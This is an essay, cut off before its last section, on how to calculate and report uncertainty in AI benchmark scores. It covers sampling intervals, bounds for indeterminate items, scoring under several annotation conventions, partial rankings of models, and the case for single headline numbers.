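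The evaluator should fix the annotation convention before seeing the results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that choices made after looking at the data can invalidate a p-value, even if the analyst runs only one test. If a developer scores a model against five defensible keys and publishes only the best result, that score is biased, even though each key is acceptable by itself. Evaluators sometimes discover a convention only when they look at the errors. They can still report its effect if they apply it to every system and state that they added it later.

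Finally, the reference should *suit the claim*. A verbatim transcript is the right reference for a system that will produce court records, and an edited one is better for subtitles. When someone is removing personal data from a document, it matters little whether the labels include "Dr" in a name, but it does matter whether they include a flat number. In one of Kulshreshtha and colleagues' invented examples, one set of labels has "Flat 4B, 12 Harbour Road" and the other has "12 Harbour Road". A system that follows the second set would leave "Flat 4B" in the text, so the shorter version is a poor reference for a claim about privacy, even if it is good enough for finding the street on a map.

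These tests also keep the list of conventions short. Statisticians call it a *multiverse analysis* when they repeat an analysis under many defensible choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. The same can happen with a benchmark, because each added convention can widen the range of scores but never narrow it.

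## Calculating and stating a range

Once an evaluator has scored a system under a short list of legitimate conventions, the scores have to be turned into something a reader can interpret. Many readers take any range next to a score for a margin of error, like the one in an opinion poll. But a range can also come from not knowing which answers are valid, or from scoring the same outputs by different rules:

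| Range | What could have been different | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | The items in the benchmark | More items |
| Bounds | The answers that are valid on unchecked items | Checking the items |
| Convention range | The rule that produced the score | A good reason to drop a rule |

### The sampling interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar items. The system has a true average score on that population, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. The standard error of the estimate is

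SE = √(variance of the item scores / n)

If every item is simply right or wrong and S is the share the system got right, this becomes

SE = √(S × (1 − S) / n)

The 95% interval for a score S with standard error SE is S ± 1.96 × SE. For a system that gets 800 of 1,000 items right, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points, so the interval is 80% ± 2.5 points, or 77.5% to 82.5%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

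NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the score on all questions like them. Some evaluators care only about benchmark accuracy. For them, the only source of chance is that a model may answer the same question differently next time, so the usual formula gives an interval that is too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and evaluators who report an interval should state which accuracy it is for.

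Asking each question several times reduces the variance that comes from randomness in the answers, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times then halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. The evaluator should average the answers to each question first, because four answers to one question do not count as four independent questions. Miller also advises against making a model less random just to reduce the variance of its score. On a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, making the model always give its most likely answer would triple the part of the variance that repeats cannot reduce.

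### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula breaks down on small benchmarks. If a system gets all 20 items of a test right, S × (1 − S) is zero, and the interval is 100% plus or minus nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often the interval contained the truth. With 100 items, the 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and on small benchmarks the bootstrap was unreliable too. For right-or-wrong items they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

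[S + z²/2n ± z × √(S(1 − S)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 800 out of 1,000, it runs from 77.4% to 82.4%, almost the same as Miller's, so an evaluator can use it for large benchmarks too.

A more serious problem arises when items come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage. A system that misunderstands the passage may miss all ten. If 1,000 items came from 100 passages and the system always got a whole passage right or wrong, there would really be only 100 observations, and the interval would be 7.8 points either way instead of 2.5. Miller's *clustered* standard error corrects for this by adding a term for how strongly the results within a group go together:

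clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − S)(sⱼ − S) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i. On the reading test DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that some benchmarks take all their problems from two to ten sources. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped items, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size they tried.

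A correct interval can still mislead readers who mistake what it represents. Some charts show one standard error either way instead of a 95% interval, which makes the uncertainty look about half as large, as *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under the score. This works if the caption says that the bracketed number is a standard error, since "80.0 (1.3)" and "80.0 ± 2.5" describe the same result.

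None of these corrections covers the choice of scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines scores that depend on a language model acting as judge. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that also included variation between judges and prompts. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, because more data narrows the interval without correcting the shift caused by the choice of judge and prompt.

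### Not knowing which answers are valid

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if unlimited data of the kind available would still only narrow it to a range. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) begins with missing answers. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they own a car, 900 reply, and 540 of those say yes. The share of owners is 54% if none of the other 100 has a car and 64% if all of them do. The range would be just as wide if the survey asked 100,000 people and a tenth of them still didn't reply.

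Reporting 60% assumes that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, which the survey can't test. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He recommends starting with the range that needs no such assumption, then showing how far each added assumption narrows it, so that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the starting range.

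A benchmark is missing information when a system's answer differs from the key and nobody has checked whether that answer is also valid. Guerdan and colleagues define a system's *true performance* as the share of items on which its response is in the valid response set. In their simulation, the gold-label score was lower than true performance, but the size of the gap depends on how they generated the data, so the simulation can't show how large the gap is on real benchmarks.

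Finding the valid response set for every item would resolve the uncertainty, but it can be too expensive and would have to be repeated whenever the items changed. Guerdan and colleagues therefore offer two bounds that are cheaper to calculate. The *prevalence bound* requires only an estimate of the share of items that are indeterminate, while the *partition bound* requires a list of those items.

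Assuming for now that the gold label is always among the valid answers, the system that agrees with the key on 800 of 1,000 items is correct on all 800, so its true performance is at least 80%. If the evaluator knows that 15% of the items are indeterminate but not which ones, the best case for the system is that all 150 are among the 200 items on which it disagreed with the key, and its answer to each is valid. It would then have 950 correct answers, so its true performance lies between 80% and 95%.

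Now suppose that reviewers identify the 150 items, and that the system disagreed with the key on 60 of them. The other 140 disagreements are on items with a single valid answer, so they are definitely wrong. At most 860 answers can be correct, and the range shrinks to between 80% and 86%. In general, if S is the gold-label score, q the share of indeterminate items, and d the share of items that are indeterminate and on which the system disagreed with the key:

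- prevalence bound: from S to S + q, or to 100% if that is lower
- partition bound: from S to S + d

If all the items are yes-or-no questions, the partition gives an exact score instead of a range. Both answers to an indeterminate item are valid, so all 60 disputed answers are valid and true performance is exactly 86%. If the items have more options, some of the 60 may be wrong on every reading, and only checking them will narrow the range. Checking 60 answers takes much less work than finding every valid answer to 1,000 questions.

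Assuming that a system disagrees with the key equally often on all items can make the range too narrow. In the example, an evaluator who knew only that 15% of the items were indeterminate might assume a 20% disagreement rate on those items, the same as on the rest. That would give 30 disputed answers and an upper bound of 83%. But the system disagreed with the key on 60 of the 150 indeterminate items, or 40%, as one might expect where a second answer is available. If more than half of those 60 answers were valid, the true score would be above 83%.

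Both bounds depend on how well the indeterminate items are identified. If reviewers examine a random 200 of the 1,000 items and find 30 indeterminate, the share in the whole benchmark could plausibly be from about 11% to 20%, and the upper end of the prevalence bound could be close to 100%. To partition the items, Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much raters or models agree and treating those below some threshold as indeterminate. This takes little effort, but it would misclassify an item as determinate if a uniform group of raters happened to agree on it. If 20 of the 140 answers marked wrong were on such items, true performance could be as high as 88%.

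Using a panel of language models to find the items doesn't avoid the problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes the general point that agreement among raters can't establish their accuracy unless their errors are independent. It relies instead on calibration against outside evidence, which here would mean a sample of items that people have checked carefully.

### Adding sampling error to the bounds

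The range from 80% to 86% describes these 1,000 items. To make a claim about similar items, the evaluator has to widen the range at both ends to account for sampling error. The lower end becomes 80% minus 2.5 points. The upper end becomes 86% plus 2.2 points, based on a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000). The combined range is roughly 77.5% to 88.2%.

With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the sampling error around 80% shrinks to 0.8 points, and the combined range narrows to between 79.2% and 86.7%. The bounds are still 80% and 86%. Most of the remaining width comes from unchecked answers, so additional money would be better spent on a reviewer than on more items.

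The combined range is slightly wider than necessary. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) observes that an analyst usually wants an interval that contains the true value, not the whole range of possible values. Because the true value can't be near both bounds when they are far apart compared with the sampling error, as they are here, 1.645 standard errors at each end are enough for 95% coverage. This gives a range of 77.9% to 87.8%. The difference is small, and the simpler calculation is more cautious.

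### When the key may be wrong

If some gold labels are not valid answers, the lower bound no longer holds, because the system may have got credit for matching a wrong label. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows what can still be learned when the analyst knows only that the share of erroneous records is at most λ. If the errors can fall anywhere, the true proportion lies within λ of the observed one.

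Suppose at most 2% of the keys are wrong, about the share that reviewers have found on MMLU. In the worst case, the system agreed with all 20 wrong keys, so only 780 of its agreements are correct. In the best case, all 20 wrong keys are among the 140 disagreements that had looked like definite errors, and the system answered those 20 items correctly. The partition bound widens from 80–86% to 78–88%, and the prevalence bound becomes 78–97%.

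The range narrows if we assume that wrong keys are equally common among items the system answers correctly and items it gets wrong. Its true score then equals its score on the items with good keys. Ignoring second valid answers, that score is between 780/980 and 800/980, or 79.6% to 81.6%, instead of 78% to 82%. But the assumption is doubtful because hard benchmark questions probably have more wrong keys than easy ones.

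A search that finds 2% of keys wrong doesn't justify setting λ at 2%, because it may have missed others. Horowitz and Manski cite a statistics text that considers 1–10% gross errors normal in routine data. At 10%, the bound would be ten points in either direction. Checking a random sample of keys takes a few hours and provides a better basis for λ than a figure from another benchmark.

### Scoring under every convention on the list

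Bounds apply to facts that somebody could look up, but when answer keys differ by convention, there may be nothing further to find out. A key that includes titles in names and one that omits them are both correct under their own rules, so the evaluator can only report the score under each.

The model for this is the multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They proposed it because researchers have to decide whom to exclude and how to code the answers, and every reasonable combination of decisions turns the same raw data into a different data set, perhaps with a different result. Their example was a study of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, where a single data set turned out to be misleading.

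For a benchmark, the evaluator lists the choices that have more than one legitimate option, and the options for each. For example, two ways of treating titles, two matching rules and three ways of settling annotators' disagreements make 2 × 2 × 3, or twelve, combinations. The evaluator scores the same outputs under all twelve and publishes every score. The convention range runs from the lowest score to the highest. If there are too many scores for a table, the evaluator can use the plots described in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021), which show all the results at once.

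Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did this for a language-model judge. The benchmark was Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions, made from three choices with two options each. The instructions either used the benchmark's own criteria or put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label, and it either did or didn't see a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. The table shows the score of one of the two models, GPT-4.1 mini, where 50 means the judge rated the two equally on average:

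| Instructions to the judge | No task description | Coding description |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, reasoning first | 53.45 | 53.87 |
| Accuracy first, reasoning first | 52.96 | 53.09 |
| Original criteria, label only | 49.36 | 49.92 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | 49.74 |

The convention range is 49.36 to 53.87, but the full table is more useful than the two endpoints because it shows that nearly all of the range comes from one choice. Asking for the label alone lowers the score by 3.7 points on average, while each of the other two choices moves it by less than half a point. Steegen and colleagues list identifying the choices that matter most as one of the benefits of a multiverse analysis. An evaluator who saw this table could concentrate on whether the judge should reason first rather than on the wording of the criteria. The label-only instructions also dropped some other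 steps, such as checking the answers for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

Yorke also ran every setup at least twice without changing anything. Three runs of the default instructions gave 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, even though the judge was set to be as consistent as possible. If a convention moves the score by half a point, that effect therefore can't be distinguished from the variation between identical runs. Between runs of the default setup, the judge's verdict on who had won, or whether there was a tie, changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of those changes cancelled out in the average, so the repeats matter even more to anyone who uses the individual verdicts.

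The eight scores form two clusters, one just under 50 and the other around 53. Their average is 51.5, a score that none of the eight setups produced. An unweighted average also depends on how many versions of each option the evaluator listed. If Yorke had tried four ways of asking for a label and only one way of asking for reasons, the average would have been lower with the same models.

A weighted average makes sense when the weights describe something real. Suppose a customer needs verbatim transcripts for 80% of its recordings and edited ones for the rest. At the error rates given earlier for RevAI's verbatim setting, 8.03% and 12.33%, this customer could expect an average error rate of about 8.9% if its recordings resemble the ones in the test. Without such a basis for the weights, the evaluator should report the scores separately. Good reasons for choosing particular weights are scarce,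 and Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

### Scores over many prompts

Evaluators have a similar problem when they choose how to word a prompt. But changing the prompt produces new outputs, whereas changing the annotation convention only changes how existing outputs are scored. An evaluator who merges the range of scores across prompts with the range across conventions can't tell whether the system or the scoring rule is unstable.

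A single prompt can be a lucky or an unlucky choice, so a leaderboard that compares single-prompt scores partly reflects luck. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. It ran the models with many prompts and compared the resulting scores with the published ones. For several tasks, the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of the distribution, while Qwen3's published score on a search task was near the top.

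The prompt affects scores more on some tasks than on others. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on programming tasks and reported averages over several prompts. It found that scores for finding security flaws, writing tests and reviewing code varied noticeably with the prompt, while scores for translating code between programming languages were fairly stable. Most models kept their rank.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reviews the main proposals for reporting such results. Mizrahi and colleagues choose a summary to suit the use, and Cao and colleagues report the worst, best and average score over rewordings of each question. Polo and colleagues estimate quantiles, such as the score that a system exceeds with 95% of prompt templates. Lior and colleagues calculate how many rewordings are needed for a stable estimate. The paper itself proposes measuring how often the system answers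 each question correctly across different wordings, and reporting the distribution of those rates. An average of 80% could mean that a system answers 80% of the questions correctly however they are worded, or that it fails each question in one wording out of five. In the first case the user needs a better system for certain questions, while in the second rewording the question might be enough.

Averaging over prompts is easier to justify than averaging over answer keys. Different wordings of a request are plausibly a sample of what users would type, so the average score across them estimates the performance a user will get. Messing's method treats judges and prompts as sources of random variation and includes that variation in the standard error. Treating the choice between verbatim and edited transcripts as random variation would be odd, because no user wants a transcript halfway between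 the two.

### How a range can mislead

Including an implausible convention on the list makes the range too wide. Standard software often puts the English words "Question" and "Answer" around test items in other languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that this put a small Spanish model at a disadvantage. With the English words, the gap between the English and Spanish results on a science test was 5.3 points, and replacing them with Spanish words reduced it considerably. A range that included the English template would make the Spanish model's ability look more uncertain than it is. The coding description on Yorke's list is a milder case, because it was wrong for the 247 prompts about mathematics. Leaving it out lowers the top of the range from 53.87 to 53.45.

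Leaving out a legitimate convention can make the range too narrow. In the earlier example with titles in names, system A scored 80% when the key included titles, 60% when it didn't, and 80% when either answer counted. If A's developer lists only the two conventions that give 80%, the range has zero width and the score looks robust. Spector's *Multiverse Analysis Can Increase Research Integrity* contrasts multiverse analysis with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the ones they like. A range that omits legitimate conventions is closer to p-hacking, and readers can detect the omission only if the evaluator published the list of conventions before scoring.

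A reader may also mistake a range for a statement about probability. Bounds of 80% and 86% don't make 83% more likely than 86%, and if all the items were yes-or-no questions, 86% would be the only possible value. If a system scores above 75% under nine out of ten conventions, that means only that the evaluator listed nine such conventions, not that there is a 90% chance that the system is better than 75%.

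The 95% in a 95% sampling interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true score if someone repeated the whole exercise many times with new items. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread it as the probability that the true score lies in this particular interval. A Bayesian interval does allow that reading, but only given an assumption about which scores were plausible beforehand.

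### What to print

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), which examined how benchmarks with images grade rambling answers, recommends that evaluators state the grading rule, report how often it affects the result, and publish more than one number. This takes only a few lines. The results line can give the score under each grading convention, whereas Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise the effect of changing the answer key in one reference-sensitivity band.

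Suppose the evaluator of the 1,000-item benchmark chose two alternatives to the published key before scoring. Accepting regional spellings turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and raises the score to 81.2%. The second annotator's key gives the system credit on 13 more items and takes it away on 32, for a score of 78.1%. The evaluator should report all 45 changes, because the net loss of 19 hides how often the two keys disagree. The full entry could then read:

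> Accuracy was 80.0% (800 of 1,000 items) in one run, scored by exact match against the published key. The 95% sampling interval, for similar items under the same key, is 77.5–82.5%. Accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 81.2% across three conventions fixed before scoring. It was 78.1% with the second annotator's key (45 items changed), 80.0% with the published key, and 81.2% with the published key and regional spellings accepted (12 items changed). If every valid answer counts, accuracy is between 80% and 86%, with 150 items marked indeterminate and assuming that the published key is always valid.

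## Comparing systems and making decisions when scores are ranges

To compare two systems, an evaluator has to look at their scores under the same convention, one convention at a time. Overlapping ranges are not enough to call the systems tied. Suppose one system's convention range is 78–81% and another's is 80–83%. The first system may get its 81% and the second its 80% under different conventions, so comparing those two scores would mean using a different scoring rule for each system.

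### Comparing within each convention

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, provide a good example. They scored six older chatbots on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare two models' answers and either pick a winner or call a tie. To turn these votes into scores, they had to decide how much a tie is worth, and they tried six rules. The table shows the rules that gave the lowest and highest scores, and the one they used for their main results:

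| Model | Tie counts as a loss | Tie earns half | Tie counts as a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.754 | 0.847 | 0.930 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.724 | 0.840 | 0.939 |
| Claude v1 | 0.668 | 0.778 | 0.869 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.706 |
| Alpaca 13B | 0.154 | 0.290 | 0.406 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.222 |

GPT-4 scores higher than Claude v1 under all six rules, by 0.061 to 0.086, even though more than half of each model's range overlaps the other's. GPT-4's range is 0.754 to 0.930 and Claude v1's is 0.668 to 0.869. The choice of rule changes GPT-4's score by up to 0.176 but its lead by at most 0.025, because a more generous rule for ties raises both models' scores.

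A change of convention can also move two systems' scores in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with titles in names, or move one much more than the other, as happened with the two keys for personal data. Overlapping ranges don't show which of these cases applies, so the evaluator needs each system's score under each convention. If two ranges over the same conventions don't overlap, the system with the higher range leads under every convention.

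Sampling intervals cause a similar confusion. On the test of AI agents in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of tests of professional work, Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% ± 4.7 and Fable 5.1 scores 68.6% ± 4.9. The intervals overlap between 70.8% and 73.5%, but if they are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 6.9 ± √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.9 ± 6.8 points, which just excludes zero. Since both models did the same tasks, their results are probably correlated, which would make the interval narrower. Opus 5.5, at 73.5%, is two points behind Sonnet 5.5, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

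### Partial rankings

An ordinary ranking puts every system above or below every other. In a *partial ranking*, system A is above system B only if A leads under every convention on the list:

A is above B if S(A, c) > S(B, c) for every listed convention c

The partial ranking leaves two systems unordered if each leads under at least one convention. In the MT-Bench example, it orders 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-3.5 Turbo leads by 0.009 when ties count as wins and GPT-4 leads under the other five conventions. Both rank above Claude v1, followed by Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA.

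Even when two systems can't be ranked overall, one may be much better for a user who wants titles included in names and much worse for a user who doesn't. A user who knows which convention fits their purpose can use the scores under that convention.

This definition ignores sampling error, so a lead of 0.001 under every convention would be enough to count A as better. A stricter version also requires the sampling interval for A's lead to lie above zero under each convention. For a single pair of systems, the stricter version needs no correction for the number of conventions, because each extra test makes it harder to establish that A is better. An evaluator who tests many pairs still has to correct for the number of pairs.

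Adding a convention can remove a ranking between two systems but can't create one, so including many doubtful conventions can leave nearly every pair of systems unranked. The tests for whether a convention is legitimate therefore matter as much for comparing systems as they do for the width of a range.

### Experts and crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines what happens to a ranking when a different group of people supplies the labels. Its main data set, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed half the time (50.1%), so the experts' majority label would often depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other.

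Even on these comparisons, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the ranking of the six models was the same with either group's labels. Jha found the same pattern in 246 MT-Bench comparisons judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. The groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of them, and the ranking of all six models was again the same.

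When a comparison is reversed, one model loses a win and another gains it. If a model gains about as many wins as it loses, its average barely changes. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. These changes were too small to reorder the models, but two adjacent models in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places.

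When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the draws. Jha then estimated how often this would happen on larger leaderboards:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves | Expected share of pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 2% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 7% |

The estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced over the same 20-point span as the original six, and that the change of group shifts each model's win rate independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The difference between two models' shifts then has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With six models, each neighbouring pair has a little over a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the five pairs swaps is about 28%.

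The last column, based on the same assumptions, makes the result less alarming. On a leaderboard of twenty models, at least one pair would almost certainly swap, but about 93% of pairs would keep their order. Swaps are unlikely to affect a choice between first and tenth place, but they could affect one between first and second.

The assumptions are rough. The shifts can't be fully independent, because one model's win is another's loss. Six shifts are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and it could plausibly be as low as 1.2 points or as high as 4.7. At 1.2 points, the chance of a change would be below 0.6 among ten models but still above 0.99 among twenty. Jha regards the figures for larger leaderboards as lower bounds, because real leaderboards have more models with similar scores. Some of the shift might also appear if one pair of crowd workers replaced another, and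 the study doesn't separate that effect from the difference between crowd workers and experts.

Jha also tested rules for comparisons on which the two members of a group disagree. In this table, A and B are the two answers in a comparison, and the last column counts the pairs of models that experts and crowd workers rank differently:

| Rule when two raters disagree | Opposite winners | Pairs of models reordered |
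|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison | 9.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Record a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 15 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 15 |

Under the last rule, a partial ranking that treats the experts' and crowd workers' labels as two conventions would order only 11 of the 15 pairs. But this rule shouldn't be on the list, because an evaluator has no good reason to favour whichever answer happened to be labelled A. Recording a tie treats both answers alike and leaves the ranking complete.

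A stable ranking of systems doesn't show that the individual labels are reliable, which matters to people who use the labels directly. Developers who use a language model to judge answers, for example, often check how well it agrees with people. Jha tested three such judges, and all three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap matched the crowd workers' label 53.8% of the time and the experts' label 46.9% of the time. A developer who reports either figure as "agreement with humans" should say whether those humans were crowd workers or experts.

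### Whether STABLEVAL disagrees

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that annotator disagreement makes rankings fragile, but their results don't support the conclusion that rankings depend more on the raters than on the systems' abilities.

They propose an alternative to the majority vote. Their method assumes that each answer has an unknown true quality level (incorrect, partly correct or correct) and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of mistakes. A strict annotator, for instance, often marks correct answers as partly correct. The method alternates between estimating the quality of the answers from the labels and estimating the annotators' patterns from the answers, until the estimates stop changing. An answer's credit is then its expected value:

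credit = P(incorrect) × 0 + P(partly correct) × 0.5 + P(correct) × 1

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the answer earns 0.75. A system's score is its average credit.

To measure how stable the rankings were, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly removed annotators at random and ranked the systems again. On MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers, a typical model's best and worst ranks were one place apart with majority voting and two thirds of a place apart with the new method. Switching from majority voting to the new method raised Vicuna's score from 0.478 to 0.622, but all six models kept their order.

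The rankings changed much more on a set of medical summaries, where five of six systems changed rank between the two methods. That set has only 39 summaries and two annotators, and the new method was slightly less stable there than majority voting. On the other two data sets, each with only two systems, the order never changed. In simulations where 40% of the annotators gave deliberately bad labels, majority voting still had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%.

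These results are compatible with Jha's. Removing some annotators at random is a milder change than replacing crowd workers with experts, but both studies found a lot of disagreement about individual answers and little change in the ranking of six models. Neither study measured whether scores depend more on the raters than on the models' ability. On MT-Bench, the new method's scores run from 0.131 for LLaMA to 0.847 for GPT-4, so a change of raters that shifted scores by a few hundredths could reorder models with similar scores but not the whole list.

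Bonagiri and colleagues also offer a proof that majority voting is unstable whenever a single vote decides at least one item. But flipping an item changes the ranking only if two systems have nearly the same score, as they acknowledge in their proof sketch. One changed vote would not reorder two systems that are ten points apart on a thousand items.

### The case for one number

The best argument for single-number scores is that they can rank systems reliably even when the scores are unreliable. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made this argument in the most detail. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the usual complaints about benchmarks, such as that developers game them and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. In an essay with the same title for the institute,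 he accepts these complaints and asks why benchmarks have nevertheless driven so much progress. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one data set to another, but accuracy figures don't. Models that do well on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, also tend to do well on other image collections. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web data, made it as unlike ImageNet as possible, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites another test, in which Recht and colleagues collected new photographs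 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

This is strong evidence that a benchmark is useful for ranking image classifiers, and that a score of "76%" shouldn't be read as how often a classifier is right. It is weaker evidence that the annotation convention doesn't matter, because the designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from that data set's own labels and could pick up its conventions. A language model has usually learned its conventions elsewhere. If it uses British spelling, for example, a key that follows American spelling will favour competitors that use American spelling.

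Hardt himself limits the claim. Language models have trained on different amounts of material resembling a given test, so a worse model may rank higher because it trained on more of this material. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports his explanation. Models ranked differently on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more alike after every model had been trained on the task. This remedy isn't much use to someone choosing a model to use as sold, because it ranks the retrained versions.

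When a ranking averages each model's ranks across tasks, adding other models can also change which of two models leads, a weakness Hardt compares to a problem with voting systems. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models are then added that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this particular problem.

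A single number also makes it easier to compare systems over time. If a benchmark keeps the same items and scoring rule for years, readers can compare a new system with an old one, which would be harder with a range whose list of conventions keeps changing. But benchmarks themselves change often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of a widely used index, lists fourteen "legacy evaluations", including version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a coding test that the index now uses in version 4.0. Keeping the headline convention fixed preserves whatever continuity there is. If the convention has to change, the evaluator can score saved outputs under both the old and the new rule to connect the two series.

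Requiring everyone to report a single accuracy score against the same answer key can also prevent selective reporting, because developers can't search for a more flattering key. With ranges, a developer can quote the top of its own range and the bottom of a competitor's, or add conventions until a loss looks uncertain. This is a good reason to fix in advance both the convention for the headline score and the list of conventions used to compute the range.

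But a single ranking also gives people a precise target to manipulate. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena. They used a model that gives each system a skill value θ and predicts that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Removing five carefully chosen votes out of 57,477, or reversing three, changed which system came first. Putting another system ahead with confidence intervals that didn't overlap took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the data sets. A rule that declares a winner only when the lead is clear is therefore harder to manipulate. These are worst cases, and changing up to 30 votes at random had almost no effect on the overall ranking.

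Finally, reporting one number costs less. A second answer key can cost as much as the first, and that money could buy more items. But conventions in the scoring program, such as whether "colour" matches "color", take almost no work to vary once the outputs are saved. When a second key is needed, it may be enough to write it for a sample of the items. The comparison of keys for personal data used only about a tenth of the benchmark's prompts, and that was enough to detect the change in the gap between the annotators.

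The sensible compromise is to report one headline score, under a convention fixed in advance, with the convention range beside it. The headline score keeps comparisons simple, and the range helps readers avoid giving too much weight to differences of a few points. The evaluator should also publish each system's score under every listed convention, because readers can't work out a partial ranking from the ends of the ranges alone.

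Even a well-chosen headline convention won't suit everyone. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and other software topics, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what developers want. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and people still picked a winner for 79% of them. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose the kinds of prompts that matter to them and see the resulting ranking. A user then gets one number that fits their purpose, and may not need a range that covers other people's priorities.

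### Decisions with a threshold

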